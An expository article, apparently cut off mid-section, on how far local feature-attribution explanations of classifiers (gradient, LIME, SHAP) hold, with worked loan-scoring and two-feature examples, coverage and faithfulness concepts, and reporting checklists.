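# How far local explanations of a classifier's decisions hold

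## What a feature-based explanation says about one decision

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. A bank might use one to sort loan applications into "approve" and "refuse". The program receives each input as a list of features, such as an applicant's income and missed payments, the brightness of each pixel in an X-ray, or the words in a product review. It computes a score from these features and uses the score to choose a category. When there are two categories, the choice usually depends on whether the score is above or below zero, so the bank's classifier would approve applications that score above zero and refuse those that score below.

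A learning algorithm usually fits the scoring formula to past examples, and the result may be a neural network with millions of parameters or a "random forest" that combines a thousand decision trees. An engineer can inspect every parameter and still be unable to tell a particular applicant why the bank refused the loan. The applicant may have a legal right to know. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, cite Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act as a law that already establishes such a right, though its interpretation remains in dispute. They argue that on any interpretation, the explanation must be based on the classifier and the applicant's own data, so a developer cannot simply invent it.

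Feature attribution, a common way to explain a single decision, gives each feature a number for its part in that decision. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it as distributing credit or blame for a single prediction among the features of the input. These methods divide up the classifier's score rather than its label, and they differ considerably in how they divide it.

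### Three recipes, one loan

Suppose a bank scores applicants with the formula

$$f = 2 \times \text{income} - 3 \times \text{missed payments} - 4,$$

where income is in tens of thousands of euros. The application form also asks for age, which the formula ignores. The score is additive: each feature contributes its own term, and no term depends on two features at once. An applicant who earns 50,000 and has missed one payment scores 10 − 3 − 4 = 3, and the bank approves the loan. The average applicant at this bank earns 40,000, has missed two payments and scores −2.

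The oldest of the three recipes is the gradient, the list of the score's rates of change:

$$\nabla f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\right).$$

Each entry measures how fast the score changes when one feature moves slightly and the others stay put. For the loan, the entries are 2 for income, −3 for missed payments and 0 for age. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) used the gradient of the predicted class probability in this way. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the idea to images, shading each pixel by the size of its gradient to make a "saliency map". They started from a linear score, where the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance. A neural network's score is far from linear, so they replaced it with its best linear approximation around the one image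 (a first-order Taylor expansion) and used the weights from that. The approximation is good only near the image.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs no access to the classifier's internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the input with some features switched off, for example by deleting words or greying out patches of an image.
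2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the score.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a simple linear model to the recorded scores, with the close copies counting most.

The linear model is a surrogate, a simple stand-in that imitates the classifier near one input, and its coefficients are the attribution. In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate $g$ that minimises

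$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros recording which features are still on, $D$ is a distance, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of features with non-zero coefficients, so that a person can take the result in. In their own illustration, a doctor sees that "sneeze" and "headache" counted towards a prediction of flu and "no fatigue" counted against it.

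To run LIME on the loan, somebody has to decide what "off" means for an income. Let it mean the bank's average. Age makes no difference, which leaves four distinct copies:

| Income | Missed payments | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (applicant's own) | 1 (applicant's own) | 3 |
| 4 (average) | 1 (applicant's own) | 1 |
| 5 (applicant's own) | 2 (average) | 0 |
| 4 (average) | 2 (average) | −2 |

A surrogate that starts at −2, adds 2 when income is on and adds 3 when missed payments is on matches all four scores exactly, whatever the weights. Real software for tabular data cuts each feature into ranges and scores the range the applicant falls into. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved that when this version is applied to linear scores, its coefficients are proportional to the true ones, and unused features get zero apart from sampling noise. But *Explaining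 the Explainer* (2020) contains a proof that changing a single parameter of LIME can make an important feature disappear from the explanation.

SHAP borrows from game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the score as the payoff. Write $v(S)$ for the expected score when only the features in the set $S$ are known. In practice, software usually estimates it by leaving those features at the applicant's values and filling in the rest from background data, a collection of reference inputs that stand in for "absent" features. The attribution of feature $i$, out of the full set $F$, is then

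$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the feature's marginal contribution, the change in the expected score when feature $i$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction is the probability that, if the features were added in random order, exactly those in $S$ would come before $i$. So $\phi_i$ is the average of the marginal contributions over all orders. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so for inputs with many features the software has to sample them.

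In the loan example, income raises the score from −2 to 0 if it is added before missed payments and from 1 to 3 if it is added after. The increase is 2 either way, so income's attribution is 2. By the same reasoning, the attribution for missed payments is 3. Added to the average score of −2, the two attributions give the applicant's score of 3. For any linear score with independent features, a feature's attribution simplifies to $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, its weight times the difference between its value and its average.

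| Recipe | Income | Missed payments | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| LIME ("off" = bank average) | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| SHAP | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The signs for missed payments are opposite, but both are correct. The gradient measures the effect of one more missed payment, which would lower this applicant's score by 3. SHAP and this version of LIME measure the effect of having missed one payment instead of the average two, which raised the score by 3. Someone who sees only a bar chart with a long positive bar beside "missed payments" could easily conclude that the bank rewards missing payments.

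LIME and SHAP agree here because the score is additive. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, proved that the usual form of SHAP recovers each feature's own term for any additive score, even if the score is curved or the features are correlated. When features interact, they share part of the score, and the attribution method and background data determine how that part is split among them. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that researchers should report those assumptions alongside their attributions.

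### How much ground the explanation covers

Because the linear formula has the same gradient for every applicant, an explanation of one decision also explains all the others. This is no longer true if the bank's classifier stops rewarding income above 60,000, so that the income term never exceeds 12. The old linear formula still works as a surrogate for the applicant on 50,000, whose score doesn't change, but it gives applicants with incomes above 60,000 too high a score. This raises the question of how far from the original applicant the formula can be used.

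Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, supply the vocabulary for this. They define a local explanation of a classifier $f$ at an input $x$ as a pair: a region $R_x$, meaning a set of inputs that contains $x$, and a surrogate $g_x$ that is supposed to give the same labels as $f$ inside the region. (Here $f$ and $g_x$ stand for the labels, without the scores behind them.) Two numbers describe the pair. The local loss is the share of cases in the region where surrogate and classifier disagree,

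$$L = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\bigl[g_x(x') \neq f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\bigr],$$

where $\mu$ is the data distribution, that is, the mix of inputs that actually turn up. The coverage, which they call "local mass", is the share of all cases that fall in the region:

$$\Lambda = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\bigl[x' \in R_x\bigr].$$

(Ribeiro and colleagues use "coverage" for something else, namely how many of the important features appear in a chosen set of explanations.)

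If the region is incomes between 40,000 and 70,000, and 200 of the bank's 1,000 applicants fall in it, the coverage is 20%. The surrogate and the classifier disagree only about people who earn more than 65,000 and have missed exactly three payments. The surrogate approves these people and the classifier refuses them. If ten of the 200 applicants fit that description, the local loss is 5%.

A perfect local loss is easy to get by shrinking the region. If the region contains only the original applicant, a surrogate that always outputs "approve" is never wrong, but it is worthless because the applicant already knew the bank had approved the loan. If the region contains every possible input, the surrogate has to imitate the classifier everywhere, and if it succeeds, the bank could simply use it in place of the classifier. Useful explanations lie between these extremes. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg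 do not claim to know the ideal size, and they treat coverage as a fact to report about an explanation, without setting a target value.

A low local loss is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it only measures whether the labels match. In a region where the classifier approves everybody, any surrogate that approves everybody has zero loss, even if its coefficients are meaningless. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore regard a low loss as necessary but not sufficient for trusting an explanation.

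Most attributions are given without stating the region of inputs where they hold. A gradient implies some small ball of unknown radius around the input, and LIME's distance weights imply a neighbourhood that fades out gradually. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) point out in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* that when the scope of a local linear model is unspecified, nobody can tell whether it applies to a second input. Anchors, which are if-then rules such as "income above 50,000 and no missed payments", are an exception because the rule itself defines the region.

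It is even harder to say what region a SHAP explanation covers, and researchers disagree about whether it covers one at all. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) showed that eight popular methods, including the gradient, LIME and the regression-based version of SHAP, all amount to fitting a linear model to the classifier over some neighbourhood. Bordt and von Luxburg deny that Shapley values approximate anything locally, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg could not find a region or a surrogate classifier that corresponds to them. Much of this disagreement comes from the word "neighbourhood". For SHAP, Han and colleagues use it to mean copies of the input with features switched off, which can be far from the original. In the loan example, these copies include the average applicant, whom the bank refuses. A SHAP value therefore gives no guarantee about how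 the classifier treats people whose income differs from the applicant's by a few hundred euros.

Local and global explanations also differ in the size of the region they cover. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines both as a simple model that fits the classifier well on a region. The explanation is local if the region is a ball around one input, and global if it is the whole range of inputs on which people mean to use the classifier. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) gives an example from lending. Income alone may be a good explanation of the decision about one applicant, because the classifier would probably decide the same way about anyone else with that income. But sorting all applicants into groups that receive consistent decisions may require both income and the ratio of debt to income.

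### Faithful here, or true elsewhere

Anyone using an explanation needs to find out whether it is right about this input and, separately, whether the conclusion they want to draw from it is right about other inputs.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the classifier computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation unrelated to how the model reached it, and they suggest this may be the worst case. User satisfaction doesn't guarantee faithfulness. In another of their thought experiments, a system highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions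 with this system, even though all its explanations would be false.

Researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, so they use indirect measures of whether an explanation is faithful to it. A common one is fidelity, which is how closely a surrogate's output matches the classifier's on given inputs. These measures rest on different assumptions and can give different results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still lists validating faithfulness as an open problem.

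An explanation can be faithful to one decision and still mislead about how the model makes others. Consider an applicant who earns 90,000 at the bank that stops rewarding income at 60,000. The gradient for income is zero, which is faithful because a little more or less income would change nothing for this applicant. But it would be false to conclude that the bank's model ignores income. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they also warned that features that matter globally may not matter locally, and vice versa. An invented explanation for one applicant can also happen to name a feature that drives most decisions.

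A conclusion needs more evidence the further it reaches beyond the original input. The most limited conclusions extend only to nearby inputs, such as the same applicant with a slightly higher salary or the same review with one word changed. Gradients and LIME are meant to describe the classifier's behavior on these inputs, and local loss on a small region measures how well they do so.

Applying the explanation to other inputs from the same source, here the bank's other applicants, is a bigger inference. Most conclusions people care about, such as "the model relies on missed payments", are of this kind. Coverage now matters as much as loss, because an explanation that covers 20% of applicants provides no evidence about the other 80%. Dasgupta and colleagues formalize this inference as a condition they call sufficiency. If a program labels a photograph "savannah" and the explanation is "contains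 a zebra", then other photographs containing a zebra should also get the label "savannah". The degree of sufficiency is the share of those photographs that do.

Applying an explanation to inputs from a different source, such as another bank's customers or another hospital's X-rays, is the largest extrapolation. Researchers call the difference between the old data and the new a distribution shift. Local loss, coverage and sufficiency are probabilities under a particular data distribution, so they can change when the data change, even if the classifier and the explanation stay the same. Suppose the bank opens a branch in a richer city, where 60 of the 200 applicants in the region earn more than 65,000 and have missed exactly three payments. The local loss rises from 5% to 30%. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of a program that recognises animals. An explanation that skips special cases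 like marsupials may be reasonable in North America, but not in Australia. They conclude that faithfulness may need to be reassessed in every new setting.

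## Why an explanation is tied to the input it was made for

The bank's original formula is the easy case because it takes three points off every applicant's score for each missed payment. Most classifiers don't treat a feature the same way for every input. A formula with only two features is enough to show how an explanation made for one input can fail for another.

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each range from −1 to 1, and let the score be their product:

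$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2.$$

The classifier outputs "yes" when the score is positive, which happens when the two features have the same sign. At the input (0.5, 0.8), the score is 0.4 and the gradient is (0.8, 0.5), because the rate of change for each feature is simply the value of the other. The linear surrogate with the same score and gradient at this input is

$$g(x_1, x_2) = 0.8x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 0.4.$$

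An increase in either feature raises the score only when both are positive, which is true of a quarter of the possible inputs. But someone who saw only this surrogate would conclude that both features count towards "yes" and that $x_1$ counts for more.

### Interactions between features

Two features interact when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Here, raising $x_1$ by 0.1 adds 0.08 to the score if $x_2$ is 0.8 and subtracts 0.08 if $x_2$ is −0.8. The gradient at the input (0.5, −0.8) is therefore (−0.8, 0.5), so the attribution of $x_1$ has changed sign even though its value is the same as before. Something similar could happen at a bank if a large loan counted in favor of applicants with high incomes and against everyone else.

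Comparing scores at (0.5, −0.8) would not reveal the problem, because the surrogate outputs 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.4, the same as the classifier. An engineer who tested the surrogate on this input would still be wrong about what happens when $x_1$ goes up.

SHAP has a similar problem. If the features are independent and both average zero in the background data, SHAP splits the score of 0.4 at (0.5, 0.8) equally, giving each feature 0.2. The score and both attributions are the same at (−0.5, −0.8). Yet a small increase in $x_1$ raises the score at (0.5, 0.8) and lowers it at (−0.5, −0.8), so two applicants with identical bar charts could need opposite advice.

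Nobody knows the correct attributions for a real classifier, so it is hard to measure how much interactions between features harm its explanations. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, therefore generated 2,000 synthetic models whose formulas they knew. Each was a sum of terms, such as $x_1 + e^{x_4} + \log(x_1x_4) + x_4/x_1$. They varied the number of features, the number of terms and the number of features in each interaction, and ran SHAP, LIME and three other explainers on the models.

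An explainer gives one number per feature, but a term like $\log(x_1x_4)$ depends on two features. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore added up the explainer's numbers for features that share a term and compared the sum with what the model's terms for those features contribute. This penalized an explainer for getting the total wrong but not for how it split the total among the features. Even so, they found that errors grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. SHAP's numbers were the closest to the true contributions. LIME failed to produce any explanation for many of the harder models, which is the only reason it seemed to improve as features were added.

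Carmichael and Scheirer also tested models fitted to real data, using the cosine distance between true and explained contributions, which is zero when the two are proportional. SHAP's error was 0.003 or less on three tabular datasets and 0.049 on images of handwritten digits. LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. Part of this gap comes from the scoring. To turn a LIME coefficient into a contribution, they multiplied it by the feature's value, which gives the right answer only if the term is a straight line through zero. For the term $x^2$ at $x = 1$, the slope is 2 and the contribution is 1, so an exact slope counts as an error. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for the size of the gap between LIME and SHAP than for the claim that interactions make explanations worse.

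All of these models were sums of fairly small terms. Carmichael and Scheirer point out that a typical neural network contains more interactions, involving more features. They argue that an explainer that does badly on their models should not be expected to do well on a real black box.

### Curvature

In the two-feature example, the surrogate's error has an exact formula:

$$f - g = (x_1 - 0.5)(x_2 - 0.8).$$

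The error is zero whenever one feature keeps its original value, which is why the test at (0.5, −0.8) showed no error. It grows as both features move further from their original values. If both fall by 0.1, the error is 0.01, and each doubling of that distance quadruples the error, to 0.04 when both fall by 0.2 and 0.16 when both fall by 0.4.

The same pattern holds for any smooth score. A Taylor expansion writes the score near an input $x$ as

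$$f(x + \delta) = f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta + \dots,$$

where $\delta$ is the move away from $x$ and $H$, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that records how fast the gradient itself changes. The linear surrogate keeps the first two terms and drops the rest. The entries of $H$ off the diagonal describe interactions, while those on the diagonal describe how the score bends in a single feature. For $x_1x_2$, the diagonal entries are zero and the missing term is $\delta_1\delta_2$, which is the whole error.

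*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) gives a version of this result for language models. Some methods use only the gradient to estimate how masking part of the input changes the probability of a text. If the log-probability curves appreciably between the original and masked inputs, the estimate is off by an amount that grows with the square of the change to the input. The error may be small in directions where the log-probability is flat or where curvatures of opposite sign cancel.

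Curvature can make a local explanation misleading even with a single feature. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the score $1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. The score rises by 0.993 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, but it has nearly levelled off by the end, where the gradient is only 0.034. A saliency map would therefore show the feature as almost irrelevant. The same effect occurs with the bank that stops rewarding income above 60,000.

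Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one, then multiplying by the difference between the two. With a reference of $x = 0$, it returns the full 0.993. But this number describes the classifier's behaviour along the whole line, not just near the actual input, and it changes with the choice of reference.

Many neural networks consist of linear pieces joined together, so the gradient is constant within a piece and jumps at the border. In deep networks these jumps can be so frequent that the gradients at two similar inputs look almost unrelated. Sarpong and Commey describe attacks that exploit this by making a barely visible change to an image that leaves the prediction nearly the same but produces a very different saliency map.

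Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, measured the size of this error on five tabular datasets with three types of classifier. They fitted surrogates over neighbourhoods of various widths, drew 50,000 new points from each neighbourhood, and compared the surrogate's output with the classifier's predicted probability. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for a neural network trained on a wine dataset with 13 features.

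| Width of neighbourhood | LIME | LEMON | Surrogate that can bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.142 | 0.051 |
| 1.0 | 0.262 | 0.205 | 0.106 |
| 2.7 (LIME's default) | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| 4.0 | 0.811 | 0.339 | 0.203 |

Since these are errors in a probability, a surrogate that always output 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.5. LIME's error is already about that large at its default width, and it rises to 0.811 at the widest setting. Some of this error comes from LIME's sampling, which draws distant points and gives them small weights. LEMON also fits a linear surrogate but samples only inside the neighbourhood, so its column is a better measure of the error caused by the surrogate being linear. The last column shows Shrestha and colleagues' own method, which joins several linear pieces. Its error was about a third lower than LEMON's on average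 across all the datasets.

LIME's default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, which exceeds 1 for two or more features. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that a neighbourhood this wide isn't truly local.

The error sometimes falls as the neighbourhood widens. For a naive Bayes classifier on data about liver patients, LIME's error peaked at 0.449 at a width of 0.3 and fell to 0.023 at a width of 4. This is probably because the classifier's output is almost constant over most of a very wide neighbourhood, so a flat surrogate fits it well. Such a surrogate would be accurate on average, but useless for explaining the classifier's decision about the patient at the centre.

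Replacing the linear surrogate with a more flexible one enlarges the region where the surrogate fits, but makes it somewhat harder to read. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) proposes one such replacement. Of the 15 versions of LIME in its survey table, ten still fit a linear model.

### The number of dimensions

Suppose the user of the two-feature surrogate will accept errors of up to 0.04. The error is the product of the two moves, so it stays within the limit as long as neither feature moves by more than 0.2. The limit therefore holds throughout the square in which $x_1$ lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and $x_2$ between 0.6 and 1. If all inputs are equally likely, the square's coverage is 4%.

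The surrogate is within tolerance on about 14% of inputs, because the error is also small near the lines $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.8$. But identifying these inputs requires a formula for the error, which nobody has for a real black box.

Now suppose the classifier has ten features, and its score is the average of five such products:

$$f = \tfrac{1}{5}\,(x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + x_5x_6 + x_7x_8 + x_9x_{10}).$$

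Suppose every pair has the values (0.5, 0.8) at the input to be explained. If no feature moves by more than 0.2, the surrogate's error on each product is at most 0.04, and so is its error on their average. The tolerance and the permitted moves are the same as before, and each feature can still cover a fifth of its range. But all ten features have to stay within their limits at once, and the probability that a random input falls in this box is $0.2^{10}$, about one in ten million. As in two dimensions, the surrogate is also accurate on many inputs outside the guaranteed box, partly because errors in different pairs can cancel.

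Real data are not spread evenly over all possible inputs, which can greatly change how much of the data a box covers. If the five pairs were always copies of each other, for instance, the same ten-dimensional box would cover 4% of the data. Coverage depends on the number of ways in which inputs vary, which may be much smaller than the number of columns in the table or pixels in the image.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the coverage can also collapse when the data have a simple shape. In their theorem, the data have $d \geq 5$ features and lie on three spheres with the same center. An input is equally likely to come from each sphere and can be anywhere on it. The radii are $1-\alpha$, $1$ and $1+\beta$, with

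$$\alpha = \frac{1}{3{,}670{,}016\,d^4}, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{3{,}584\,d^2}.$$

The classifier gives one label to the inner and outer spheres and the opposite label to the middle one. Take any input on the outer sphere, any ball that contains it, and any linear surrogate on that ball. Then at least one of the following is true:

$$L \geq \frac{1}{6} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Lambda \leq 3^{1-d},$$

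where $L$ is the local loss and $\Lambda$ is the coverage. A linear explanation that disagrees with the classifier on less than a sixth of its region can cover at most one case in 19,683 when there are 10 features. With 20 features, the limit is one case in about 1.16 billion.

Each point on the middle sphere can be paired with the point directly outside it on the outer sphere. The two have opposite labels, so the surrogate can get both right only if its boundary passes between them. Because the boundary is flat and the spheres are curved and extremely close together, it can pass between them only along a narrow band. Everywhere else, both points of a pair are on the same side of the boundary, and the surrogate gets one of them wrong. In the proof, this produces an error rate of at least a third on matching patches of two neighbouring spheres. Those patches make up at least half of the cases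 in the ball, so the error rate over the whole ball is at least one sixth.

The surrogate can do better only if the ball is so small that the pieces of sphere inside it are almost flat. In high dimensions, a small piece of a sphere covers almost none of its surface. Halving the width of a small patch halves the share it covers of a circle and quarters the share it covers of an ordinary sphere. With 20 features, it divides the share by about 500,000.

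Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg chose this example to be difficult. With ten features, the gap between the middle and outer spheres is about three millionths of the radius, and few practical problems would require such fine distinctions. The classifier is also easy to explain in other terms, since its label depends only on the distance from the center. The theorem therefore limits linear explanations on balls, but another kind of explanation might still cover everything. The theorem also doesn't apply to SHAP, which has no clear region.

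They believe that explanations of image classifiers have the same problem. A saliency map is so specific to its photograph that they doubt the linear classifier it implies would work on other photographs. They base this on looking at such maps and did not measure the coverage. They are more optimistic about Anchors on tables with few features, because that method searches for rules with high coverage. Coverage also affects auditing, because the number of cases an outside auditor needs in order to check a company's explanations is roughly inversely proportional to it.

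Extra features also make SHAP values harder to calculate. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes a model trained to estimate SHAP values without access to the classifier. On synthetic datasets with 50 features, its estimates had an average correlation of only 0.13 with those of standard SHAP software. The correlation was still moderate on some of these datasets, which suggests that task complexity mattered as well as the number of features. This result applies to one way of estimating SHAP values and doesn't show that SHAP itself fails at 50 features.

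### The choice of background data

A SHAP attribution can change even when the classifier and the input stay the same, because SHAP compares the input with background data that someone has to choose.

We again consider the score $x_1x_2$ at (0.5, 0.8) and assume that the features are independent. The table shows the expected score for each set of known features under two backgrounds. In both, $x_1$ averages zero.

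| Known features | $x_2$ averages 0 | $x_2$ averages 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 0 | 0.25 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With the first background, a feature adds nothing if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so each receives 0.2. With the second, $x_1$ adds 0.25 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, for an average of 0.325. The other feature, $x_2$, adds nothing if it comes first and 0.15 if it comes second, for an average of 0.075. The two attributions add up to 0.4 under both backgrounds, but they are equal under the first and differ by a factor of more than four under the second.

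Both answers are valid. An $x_2$ of 0.8 is closer to an average of 0.5 than to an average of 0, so it gets less credit when the average is 0.5. Similarly, a bank could compare a refused applicant with all applicants or only with those it approved, and would get different reasons for the refusal. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes Shapley values as a family of definitions, with the choice of background distribution determining which one is used. Sarpong and Commey see a failure only when researchers don't disclose their baseline or when they present the resulting attribution as the only correct one.

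SHAP software often uses a random sample of the available data as its background. To test how much the choice of sample matters, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran SHAP five times on the same trained model and input, each time with a different random set of 100 background rows, a common number in the software's tutorials. For a neural network trained on a large credit dataset, two runs disagreed about the most important feature in 42.9% of comparisons. On two small datasets, one about credit and one about diabetes, the usual top feature kept its place in 96–97% of runs.

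The attributions moved very little, but rankings can still change a lot when several features have nearly equal attributions, because a small shift is enough to swap them. The background may not have caused all the variation, since the software makes other random choices that Hwang and colleagues could not fully control. Either way, an applicant who is told only the "main reason" for a refusal might have been given a different one if the bank had run the program again.

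A bank could get more consistent explanations by summarizing the background data as a few typical cases, using a clustering method called K-means. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the variation between runs. But on the large credit dataset, results from the summary were three to eight times further from the full-training-data results than those from random samples were. The summary is a different background, so SHAP consistently measures each feature's contribution against a different baseline.

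*RelShap* (2026), however, reports that taking the background from the training data or from the full dataset makes a negligible difference when the two have similar distributions, and that the choice matters when they differ substantially. This is compatible with the credit results, where every sample came from the same source but contained only 100 rows. A larger sample should help. Hwang and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations became more stable as the background grew from 100 to 1,000 rows, though this required more computation.

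Even with a perfect sample, someone has to decide how to fill in the absent features. The usual approach combines some of the applicant's values with values from other people, which can create impossible cases, such as a high earner with a low earner's tax bill. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (Li and Ting, 2025) argues that attributions based on such inputs are invalid if the aim is to understand the classifier on the data it was built for. The same objection applies to LIME's randomly altered copies. The alternative is to fill in values that are plausible given the known ones, but this requires estimating how all the features depend on each other.

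Li and Ting accept that the usual approach serves a different purpose, describing how the classifier behaves across all inputs, but they think this has limited practical use. Inputs that could never occur can still reveal what a classifier computes, for example whether its score would change if the tax bill changed and income stayed the same. If a feature affects the score only in combinations that never occur, the usual approach will give it credit and the other approach may not. Researchers sometimes describe this as a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". The two approaches agree when the features are independent, as they are in the examples above.

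### When attributions carry over

A gradient carries over to every other input if the score is linear, like the bank's original formula. A generalized additive model is more flexible. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, give its standard form:

$$y_i = \alpha + \sum_{j=1}^{p} f_j(x_{ij}) + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $y_i$ is the outcome for person $i$, $\alpha$ is a constant, $\varepsilon_i$ is random error, and each $f_j$ is a smooth curve that depends on feature $j$ alone. Because no curve involves two features, an income of 50,000 contributes the same amount to everyone's score, whatever else is in their application. Its SHAP attribution is therefore the same for everyone with that income, but it doesn't carry over to other incomes, since the curve may level off or turn down. Changing the background data shifts everyone's attribution for income by the same amount,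 so the differences between people don't change.

Some conclusions apply to other inputs even when features interact. In the two-feature example, the gradient for $x_1$ equals $x_2$, so the value of 0.8 holds for every input with $x_2 = 0.8$, whatever the value of $x_1$. Someone who knows which features interact also knows which ones must stay fixed for an attribution to remain valid, but a bar chart of the attributions doesn't show those interactions.

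In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey trace the differences between attribution methods to five choices that explanations usually leave out. The value function defines what it means for a feature to be absent, and the reference is what the input is compared with. Integrated Gradients also needs a path from the reference to the input. LIME needs a perturbation distribution, which determines the altered copies it makes of the input. Some methods for neural networks pass the score backwards from layer to layer, and they need a conservation rule for dividing it at each step.

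Sarpong and Commey turned these choices into a checklist of ten items for authors to report. The first seven describe the question and the method. For the SHAP calculation above, they might look like this:

| Item | What authors should state | Two-feature example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model, the input and the exact output they explain | The score $x_1x_2$ at (0.5, 0.8), not the "yes" label |
| 2 | What counts as a feature, and any rescaling before display | Two raw numbers, shown with their signs |
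| 3 | The reference or background data | $x_1$ averages 0, and $x_2$ averages 0 or 0.5 |
| 4 | The meaning of "absent", or the source of altered copies | Independent draws from the background |
| 5 | The path, or the method for choosing sets of features | All four sets |
| 6 | Which mathematical guarantees hold | Attributions sum to the score minus the background average |
| 7 | Sample sizes, random seeds and approximation error | Exact calculation with no sampling |

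The way a feature is represented can change an explanation. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) took a fixed classifier and rounded one continuous feature into ranges before running SHAP. Depending on the setting, between 45% and 94% of cases had a large change in their attributions even though the predicted class stayed the same. The ranking of the features barely changed, so a reader could usually still have relied on the explanation to identify the top feature, but not on the sizes of the attributions.

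The last three items concern evidence. Authors should report a sanity check, such as replacing the model's learned weights with random ones to confirm that the explanation changes. They should also give at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and list the known failures that could affect their case. In the final entry of their sample report on a credit model, Sarpong and Commey warn that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated, so the attributions understate their joint effect.

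Sarpong and Commey's checklist is a proposal that the field has not adopted as a standard. A completed checklist would let a reader reproduce the 0.325 and 0.075 in the example and understand why another team got 0.2 and 0.2. But the ten items don't include the explanation's coverage, so researchers could complete the list without reporting how many other inputs the explanation applies to.

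## What one explanation can and cannot reveal about the classifier

An explanation is evidence about a classifier only if it rules out other ways the classifier could work. In the two-feature example, a user who knows the score and gradient at (0.5, 0.8) can rule out every classifier with a different score or gradient there. But the product $x_1x_2$ and the linear surrogate $0.8x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 0.4$ both match that score and gradient. At (−0.5, −0.8), the product is 0.4 and the surrogate is −1.2, so the product gives "yes" and the surrogate gives "no".

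Infinitely many other scores fit the same explanation, including every score of the form

$$f_t(x_1, x_2) = 0.8x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 0.4 + t\,(x_1 - 0.5)(x_2 - 0.8).$$

Setting $t = 0$ gives the surrogate and $t = 1$ gives the product. The last term adds nothing to the score or the gradient at (0.5, 0.8), so the explanation is the same for every $t$. At (−0.5, −0.8), the score is $1.6t - 1.2$, so the decision is "yes" if $t$ is above 0.75 and "no" if it is below. The user would need information about $t$ from another source to predict that decision.

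### Opposite behaviour, same attribution

SHAP uses more information about the classifier than the gradient does, because it includes scores for inputs far from the original. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that including these scores doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse.

Their theorems cover every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions always add up to the input's score minus the average score over the background data:

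$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

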